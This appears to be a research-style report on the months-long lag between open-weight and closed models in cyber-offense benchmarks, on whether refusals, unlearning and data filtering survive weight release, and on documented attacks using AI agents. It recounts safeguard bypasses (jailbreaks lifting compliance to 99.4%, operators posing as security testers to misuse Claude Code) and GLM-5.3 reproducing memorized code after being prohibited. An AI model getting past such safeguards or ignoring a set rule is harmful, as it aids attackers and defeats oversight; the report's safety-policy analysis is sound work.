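Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, published in August, showed a much smaller gap with Claude Mythos 5 in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 at 83.8%, so the open model matched a closed one only two to three months older. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by more than 20 points, but it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score.

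CAISI tested GLM-5.3 and on 17 September called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It scored about 9.8 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 61%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July. The two figures may not be comparable, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3 and may have scored Mythos Preview differently. If they are, an open model caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws in less than five months.

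Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published its own assessment on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own, and that it significantly increased what malicious people could do. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the result as close to Mythos Preview's but not equal to it. CAISI's score supports Anthropic's main finding.

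Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench and nearly reached the opposite conclusion. On 2 October it had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 then scored 0.61 out of 16 on the same test, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The records showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that runs and grades an exploit, so any working exploits there would have scored nothing.

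The institute then changed three settings in the harness, mainly so that the model kept its earlier reasoning from one turn to the next. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, or 52% of the maximum, and GLM-5.2's rose to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22. 日本時事新聞 reports that GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, on seven tasks. On an eighth, it achieved the second most serious result, control over which instruction the program runs next. Opus 4.8 achieved arbitrary code execution on one task and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute published the revised finding on 30 October, four weeks after the original.

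| Date | Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | CAISI | 21.4% | – | – | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% |
| 23 July | UK AISI / CAISI, scores from The Decoder | 24.4% | 32.2% | – | Leading American models 76.2% |
| August | Z.ai, reported by Baptista and Chen | – | – | 54.4% | Mythos 5 78.0% |
| September | CAISI, reported by 日本時事新聞 | – | – | About 61% | – |
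| October | Japan's AI Safety Institute, reported by 日本時事新聞 | 21.0% | – | 52.1% | Opus 4.8 32.6% |

These ExploitBench scores differ by a few points between testers for the same model, so small gaps between rows mean little. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is far larger.

ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the protections a real browser adds, such as a sandbox, which confines a program that an attacker has taken over. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model can break into someone's computer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can, because it used GLM-5.3 to compromise six recent releases of the whole Firefox browser.

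### Multi-stage attacks, memorised code and the Cyber ECI

GLM-5.3 also did better than Kimi K3 on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, completing three of 13 at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines and fixed its own scripts when they failed. Irregular called this the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

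The cheating in Pogorelec's headline happened in other tests, so it does not undermine the result on the 13 scenarios. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized in training helped the model in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, presumably because the model could compare the altered program with the original. No rule prohibited this. In a further set of tests, Irregular prohibited the model from reproducing memorized code, but it repeatedly did so anyway.

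Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code, so the problem may not change the lag much. But it makes the absolute scores harder to trust. A model that finds a planted flaw by recalling the original file may do much worse on a company's private software, which was not in its training data.

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI gives the longest estimate of GLM-5.3's lag. To build the index, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, using a version of the method behind its general index. Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on the index and scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

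This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview, which came out less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights. Uneven progress may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. If an open model falls just short of Mythos Preview, the best closed model it matches is from before that jump, so a small shortfall in score can add a couple of months to the lag. Both estimates could therefore be about right.

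### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

AISI kept its method and its question, but by the autumn it needed harder tests. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presented results from three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first, "Doing Life", as a small corporate network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 used the same harness and tools.

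Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on the Doing Life range in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version of the range, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest range. Martin notes that AISI had reported a week earlier that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed it.

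Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models is better. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. The results rule out a very large advantage for Mythos 5 on these networks, but a moderate advantage for either model could easily go undetected.

K3.1 Pro launched four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released five months after. Measuring the lag from Mythos 5 assumes that no earlier closed model would have done as well as K3.1 Pro on the new ranges. If Mythos Preview could have, the lag would be about seven months. Both estimates are within the range AISI gave in July, and the institute concluded that the gap "has broadly held".

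The lag has held steady, but the models anyone can download have become much better at attacking networks. In July, the best model with public weights stalled a third of the way through an attack on a network without antivirus software. In November, a downloadable model sometimes completed an attack on a network that had antivirus software.

| Test | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
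| 70 short tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Combined cyber score (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Cyber ECI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Three new ranges (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4.5 to 5 months |

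### Whether distillation left Kimi K3 weak at exploits

In July, Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding but far behind in exploit development. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a company that collected Claude's answers would get plenty of general programming and very little exploit development. A model trained on those answers might therefore learn to program well without learning to develop exploits.

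If this were the main reason, providers' classifiers would be a useful defence. By keeping exploits out of public outputs, they would keep models trained on those outputs weak in the area that matters most for misuse.

Later results make that unlikely. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2's exploit score through further training alone. Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. This is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's description of these skills as "emergent", but it shows a way to acquire them without a closed model's answers. Like ordinary coding, writing exploits suits reinforcement learning because a computer can automatically check whether the result works.

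GLM-5.2's result also fits poorly with the distillation theory. The model scored even lower than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, although Z.ai was not among the three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. The best open models of that summer therefore scored poorly on exploits whether or not their developers had been accused of distillation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a less clear test than it looks. Moonshot AI says the model's extra post-training included reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work, and its improvement on AISI's ranges fits the view that Kimi K3 had not had enough practice. But Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the new model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A low ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro would therefore be weak evidence about distillation. The model's success on the ranges also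 does not show that it is good at difficult exploits, because an attacker can get through many networks with stolen passwords and badly configured machines.

Distillation may still have contributed to Kimi K3's uneven skills in July, but timing is a simpler explanation. Kimi K3 came out only three months after Mythos Preview, the first model with very strong exploit skills. With a lag of four to seven months, it would have been surprising if Kimi K3 had already caught up.

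### Why the estimates differ

Open models have usually lagged further behind closed ones on long attacks than on short tasks. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it will get through five steps 77% of the time but through 32 steps only 19% of the time. At 98% per step, the figures are 90% and 52%. Two models can therefore look almost equal on short tasks and very different on a long attack on a cyber range. Real steps aren't independent, and a good agent can recover from a mistake, but Irregular found that recovery was one of the closed models' strengths.

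Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is limited by money. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 needed an average of 11.3 million tokens to reach the first milestone, more than GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.8, yet it still cost less than Opus 4.8 because its tokens are cheaper. A token limit therefore disadvantages an open model that uses many cheap tokens, while a spending limit would favour it. The choice may not matter much for AISI's short tasks, since each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

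**Effort spent on getting the best out of a model.** The Japanese institute's first attempt underestimated GLM-5.3 by a factor of almost 14 because the harness did not suit the model. The institute noticed this extreme error because the new model had done worse than the old one, but a smaller error could easily go unnoticed. AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open models' results and has probably underestimated the models slightly. Attackers can spend months adjusting a harness to a model, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter than the published one.

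The number of attempts also affects scores. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each ExploitBench task, while the Japanese institute made one attempt per task, which probably explains some of the nine-point difference between their scores for GLM-5.3.

Faisal reports that AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, as the government testers had with other American closed models. The lags therefore measure how far open models trail what a trusted defender can use, and they would be smaller if the closed models' safeguards were on.

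CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals in place, so the open models could score higher with those refusals removed. The effect is probably small, because the recent open models rarely refused these tasks.

Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic first measured Mythos Preview's abilities by having it search for new zero-days. Most comparisons with open models instead use published vulnerabilities, and the training data may include material about these. Kimi K3 completed nothing in Irregular's research on real targets, which suggests that the lag is longer for original discoveries, but there is no good estimate of how much longer.

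Active defenders, which AISI's ranges lack, would lower every model's success rate. They might also widen the gap between open and closed models, since an attacker who loses access halfway has to change plans, which closed models have been better at. AISI's new ranges provide some evidence on this, because antivirus software did not put K3.1 Pro at a visible disadvantage. A security team that investigates alerts and shuts out an intruder would be a much harder test.

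### What a lag of several months means in capability

Time horizons can turn a lag in cyber capability into a ratio of task lengths, as Mozilla did with METR's mostly software tasks. If closed models' time horizon doubles every *d* months, then a lag of *L* months contains *L/d* doublings, and

*closed model's time horizon ÷ open model's time horizon = 2^(L/d)*

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, if open models lag by six months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best open model can. If the closed model could handle ten-hour tasks, for example, the open one could handle tasks of a little over four hours.

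AISI's estimate of the doubling time was eight months as recently as November 2025, and 4.7 months is now probably too long as well. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did significantly better than the 4.7-month trend. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI can no longer use those tasks to measure the horizon precisely. METR's November figure of about 3.6 months, mostly from software tasks, is a reasonable substitute, because METR's spring estimate for software, 4.2 months, was close to AISI's for cyber.

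| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 2.2 times | 3.2 times | 3.8 times |

How much open models have caught up since 2025 depends on the doubling time. At a constant doubling time of 4.7 months, the old lag of six to ten months meant closed models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as open models could, and the July lag of four to seven months reduced this to 1.8 to 2.8 times. If progress has since sped up to a doubling every 3.6 months, the July lag means 2.2 to 3.8 times. The speed-up would then have reversed most of the narrowing in task length, even though the lag in months is shorter.

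The ratio describes how much stronger defenders' tools are than an attacker's, if the defenders have access to the best closed models. It matters less for ordinary crime, which doesn't require the most capable model.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Open models following the old trend four to seven months behind would have matched it 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027. Instead, an open model had matched the newer Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges by November 2026, so open models caught up faster than the trend predicted, at least on long attacks.

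To catch up, open models now have to match GPT-6 Astra, which has completed the cyber range that both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to complete. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier in 2027.

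## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

A provider's classifiers, monitoring and bans do not apply to a downloaded model, so any protection has to be in the weights or take effect before the developer publishes them. No method tested so far gives lasting protection against someone determined to remove it. Trained refusals are the easiest to get past. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up longest in experiments, but those experiments covered biology, and there are good reasons to expect filtering to work less well against cyberattacks.

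### Trained refusals

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge and skills in place, so a little further training can undo it. Even a company that retrains a model for harmless work can weaken its refusals by accident, according to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026). Refusals may still stop casual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the main concern.

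In 2026, testers seldom had to remove refusals from open models, because the models seldom refused. AISI wrote in July that safeguards had left its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro "largely unimpeded". V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI easily got past those refusals. GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks. By contrast, The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, according to TechInformed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 slightly more favorably, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

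Newer models have had more refusal training, but it does little to stop a determined user. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, but Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in their simulated tests. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, and that AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it.

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. The 0.3% figure probably differs from AISI's result because a task on a simulated network looks like ordinary security work, while a direct request for help with an attack does not. If so, K3.1 Pro's refusals mostly stop people who say openly what they want, and hardly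 affect an agent given a technical task.

An open-weight developer could make its model refuse as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but attackers could remove those refusals, while many defenders would not know how or would not bother. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models had refused to read their attack log. Stricter refusals in open models could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers.

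### Removing a skill from a finished model

Unlearning is further training meant to erase particular knowledge or skills, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains very little. Tamper-resistant training has the related aim of making the weights hard to retrain afterwards.

Neither unlearning nor methods designed to resist tampering have lasted long against attack. Researchers measure resistance in training steps, each a small update to the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that tamper-resistant methods withstand at most several hundred. This is partly because unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI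 Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) by Proud and Fram, two researchers at the AI company Reflection. They wanted a method that a developer could use after a test reveals a dangerous capability, and that would remove the capability, leave related skills intact and withstand later modification. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as geography facts and the programming language Perl, on models with up to 8 billion weights. No method met all three requirements.

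Two of the altered models refused all 159 geography questions but retained the facts needed to answer them. When given a list of possible answers that included the right one, they picked it 91% of the time on average, compared with 96% for the unaltered model.

Perl was harder to remove cleanly. When Proud and Fram edited the whole model, its Perl skills declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which made it very difficult to stop at a chosen point. These edits also damaged the model's Bash skills. In three of five runs, the model lost too much Bash before it had lost enough Perl. Adding Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain did not help, and all five of the next runs failed in the same way. Much narrower edits removed a good part of the model's Perl skill without serious side effects, but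 training on eight examples was then enough to restore at least half of what it had lost.

Proud and Fram also trained models to resist one particular way of removing refusals. Under that attack, those models still refused 89% to 100% of the time, whereas models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. A different attack cut the refusal rate of both groups to 20% or less within eight training steps, so a developer has to anticipate every method an attacker might use.

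Developers usually publish weights in a less precise number format than the one they train in, and the rounding can erase small changes to the weights. In two early Perl experiments, the measured effect of unlearning was two to seven times smaller in the saved copy than in the training copy. A developer that tests only the training copy could easily overestimate how well the released copy is protected.

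The experiments used small models, and larger ones might behave differently. Still, the results make it doubtful that a company could simply remove a dangerous cyber skill it discovered shortly before release.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before the model learns from them. The main study is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI. They used keywords to find documents that might concern biological threats. In one version of the filter, a classifier then judged whether each document with at least two of the keywords was dangerous. The strictest version removed every document that the keywords caught, about 8% of the total. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

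The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filtered material. The filtered models did much worse on the chosen biology topics but as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training.

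The attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, which used 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to find good material to retrain on. Their own material was part of a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make and covered only fairly harmless substitutes for real weapons knowledge.

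The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Another safeguard, applied after training, made them much worse at this. But none of the combinations of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

In October 2026 a second team, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, questioned in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* whether missing knowledge was what had made the filtered models resistant. They retrained the same models for 293 steps. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the material used for retraining, and the filtered one reached 58.5%. They then made a change to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same. With that change, it reached 69.3%. A similar change to the unfiltered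 model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Two models can contain the same knowledge and still differ in how fast they learn, so proving that some knowledge is absent does not guarantee that it will be hard to put back.

Rosati and colleagues' results show that the tenfold advantage of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* depends on the attack and would be smaller against a cleverer attacker. The results don't quite support their conclusion that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering. On questions left out of the retraining, the altered filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some of the original gap of about 15 points remained, although its exact size is uncertain with three runs per model. Rosati and colleagues also stopped long before 10,000 steps. Filtering still keeps the removed knowledge from people who don't retrain the model, who are probably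 the majority.

Nobody knows how these results carry over to the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an encouraging result by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, less than a thousandth as many as K3.1 Pro.

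### Why cyber skills are harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but do not expect it to work for general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive. Biology often has clear categories of precise knowledge. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, could leave out every virus that infects animals, plants and other complex organisms.

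Knowledge useful for cyberattacks is harder to filter out. A filter can find a tutorial on writing exploits, but much of the skill is the same as in debugging, and a model learns it from ordinary programming material. A developer that removed all of that material would not have a coding model. Proud and Fram could not reliably remove a model's ability in Perl without damaging its ability in Bash, and exploiting a flaw is at least as closely related to fixing it as Perl is to Bash.

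Missing hacking skills are also easier to restore than missing bioweapons knowledge. A would-be bioterrorist may struggle to collect good training material, and has no quick way to check whether the model's answers are right. Exploits for old software flaws are widely available, and a computer can check whether new exploits work, so a model can also improve by practising, as GLM-5.3 did.

Information supplied in the prompt also undermines data filtering more with coding agents. An agent reads source code, documentation and vulnerability reports while it works, so it can look up many of the facts that a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may add little in biology, since a person could use the same tool directly. That is less reassuring when the agent also does the technical work and carries out the attack.

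*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* proposes a method meant to prevent a released model from later learning a chosen skill, while keeping it useful for everything else. For cyberattacks, such a method would have to block training on exploits without blocking training on other code.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried filtering on a leading open-weight model. In October it announced that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive ability, at a time of growing fear about AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did this by taking material related to cyberattacks out of the training, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives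 the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. One way to judge the size of the cut is to convert it into time. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 14 weeks after K3, and if the model's exploit skills had grown steadily over that period, the cut would be worth between two and four weeks of progress. (The lower figure counts percentage points. The higher one counts the odds of success, which is fairer when scores are close to 100%.)

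That difference would matter little to an attacker with many possible targets. It could matter more if the lost tasks were the hardest ones, which might involve the flaws defenders are least prepared for, but the overall score doesn't show which tasks were lost.

By its own figures, Moonshot achieved its stated aim. The released K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, while the uncut version would have scored higher than both. The cut therefore denied attackers very little, since anyone who wanted the better exploit-writer could use V4.1-Flash. If every open-weight developer stayed just below the best model already available, the exploit skills of open models would stop rising, but a single developer could break that pattern. Exploits are also only part of an attack, and even with the cut, K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's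 ranges.

Later training could probably restore much of what Moonshot removed. K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3, so the cut cannot have erased what K3 had already learned, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* never saw the filtered material. Further practice would also start from 81%.

The main obstacle is hardware, since retraining a model with nearly three trillion weights takes far more of it than most criminals have. However, one well-equipped group could retrain the model and publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. Moonshot's scores do not show how much training this would take. Proud and Fram's eight examples are a bad sign, but they come from a much smaller model and a different method.

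The cut still seems worthwhile. K3.1 Pro evidently remained useful to programmers, since it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A deeper cut would give more protection but would probably start to reduce the model's ordinary coding ability.

### Delay and staged release

A developer has the most control over a model before releasing it. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. According to Baptista and Chen, it added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai designed these protections to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights that people download.

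*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model before Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence. Such a delay gives the partners a small head start. It also gives the developer a last chance to change the model or cancel the release, which is more useful than anything it can do afterwards.

Two weeks was too short for outsiders to inform that decision. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after the weights were due, and AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came more than a month after its weights. If developers waited six to eight weeks and gave government testers access from the first day, the results could arrive in time to act on them. The drawback is that everybody else would get the weights later, in a market where Moonshot and Z.ai bring out a new model every few months.

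*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider what the model could do after malicious retraining. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. This supported the decision to release the weights, but it showed that the model was fairly weak rather than that a safeguard worked. A developer that ran the same test on a model like GLM-5.3 might well get a result that didn't support release.

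### Licence terms

Licence terms could help mainly with the companies that host a model for others. Moonshot already requires a separate agreement from some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3, and a developer could use such agreements to require classifiers, stored records and bans for abuse. That would restore some of a closed model's controls, at least for people who can't run a model of this size themselves. This approach would depend on the developer being willing to sue a host, possibly in another country, and on users not finding a host that ignores the terms. Z.ai gave up this option when it chose the MIT licence for GLM-5.3.

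## How attackers use open models and what limits them

Investigators have caught attackers using open-weight models in real operations, but in the best-documented case the attacker used the model through its developer's own service, not a downloaded copy. Many more cases of closed-model misuse are on record, partly because some companies that run those models look for misuse and report it. Some attackers seem to switch to models with weaker controls, while others have kept using Claude, sometimes with stolen access.

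### Chinese state-linked groups and DeepSeek

In August 2026 the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the groups used AI models to do routine tasks and to develop advanced malware. BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026) reports that they also used AI for scouting, vulnerability research and exploit writing, and names Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi among the groups that TeamT5 confirmed had used AI.

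TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, but DeepSeek's were popular. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) quotes the firm's chief analyst calling DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the hackers preferred it even to the more capable Kimi K3, partly because DeepSeek's safeguards were laxer. K3's weights had been public for only four weeks by then, so habit may explain some of the preference. Still, it fits Uren's view that ordinary hacking doesn't require the best model.

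The doubling is weak evidence about AI, because comparing attacks before and after the groups adopted it can't rule out other causes, such as new orders from Beijing. Lee also gives the Taiwanese government's count of intrusion attempts on its networks, which rose about 10%, from 2.4 million a day in 2024 to 2.63 million in 2025. That count probably includes many crude automated probes, and it ends before DeepSeek V4-Pro came out, so it doesn't refute TeamT5.

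It is also unclear how the groups ran DeepSeek. Bloomberg mentions that hackers like being able to customise it, which suggests that some of them modified downloaded weights. But its low price would also appeal to people using DeepSeek's own service. If the groups used that service, DeepSeek could in principle see what they were doing and ban them, although a Chinese company may be unable to cut off hackers who work for its own government.

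### Two operations reconstructed from the attackers' files

The evidence is much better for a smaller campaign that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described on 30 July. The attacker was a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai whose agent accidentally exposed its own working files, including session logs and target lists, to the internet.

These files show that the agent ran on DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own API. It looked for systems with known flaws, fetched published exploits and tried them. When the first set of targets proved useless, it chose another product without being told to. It didn't break into anything in the session that Unit 42 recovered, because the vulnerable systems it found either required a login or lacked a setting the exploit needed. The attacker had more success by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

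Unit 42's count of more than 460 targets in the campaign includes the manual attacks, though BigGo ファイナンス attributes the total to the autonomous agent. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) also notes that the campaign had limited impact.

This case is the clearest public support for the premise that attackers switch to open models to get around providers' controls. The attacker also had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code set up. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the attacker to choose the most permissive model. That is plausible, but the attacker barely tried Claude Code, and its history has ten entries, mostly connection tests. DeepSeek is also cheap and easy to reach from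 China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services.

Even if the attacker switched because of the controls, the switch didn't depend on published weights. DeepSeek's servers handled every request, so the company could have refused them or closed the account. A closed model from an equally permissive provider would have worked just as well.

A more successful attack took place in Taiwan in early July. The Israeli firm Dream found that a system of up to eight agents spent four days mapping 21 government systems. The agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Lee. CyberScoop reported that Dream reconstructed the operation from an archive of nearly 1,400 files it found online.

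Dream could not identify the model the attackers used, so the case may not involve an open-weight model. The headline of TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* calls the system "fully open source", probably because the attackers built it from two open-source harnesses. They had to lie about their purpose to get past the model's safeguards, but both open-weight and closed models can refuse requests, so this doesn't show which kind they used. TechRadar also points out that Dream's summary describes installed backdoors, although in its detailed account a login check blocked one. Some details are therefore uncertain, but Taiwan's digital ministry has confirmed that an AI agent broke into government agencies.

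### Attackers who kept using closed models

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack.

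The operators got past Anthropic's controls at first by posing as security testers, and Claude helped them break into real companies. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because of its scale and persistence. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it found them, warned victims and brought in the authorities. It later improved its classifiers.

Claude's refusals didn't prevent the break-ins, but monitoring let Anthropic cut the campaign short and warn victims. But Anthropic only stopped the group's use of Claude, and the group could have carried on with another model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use its own models.

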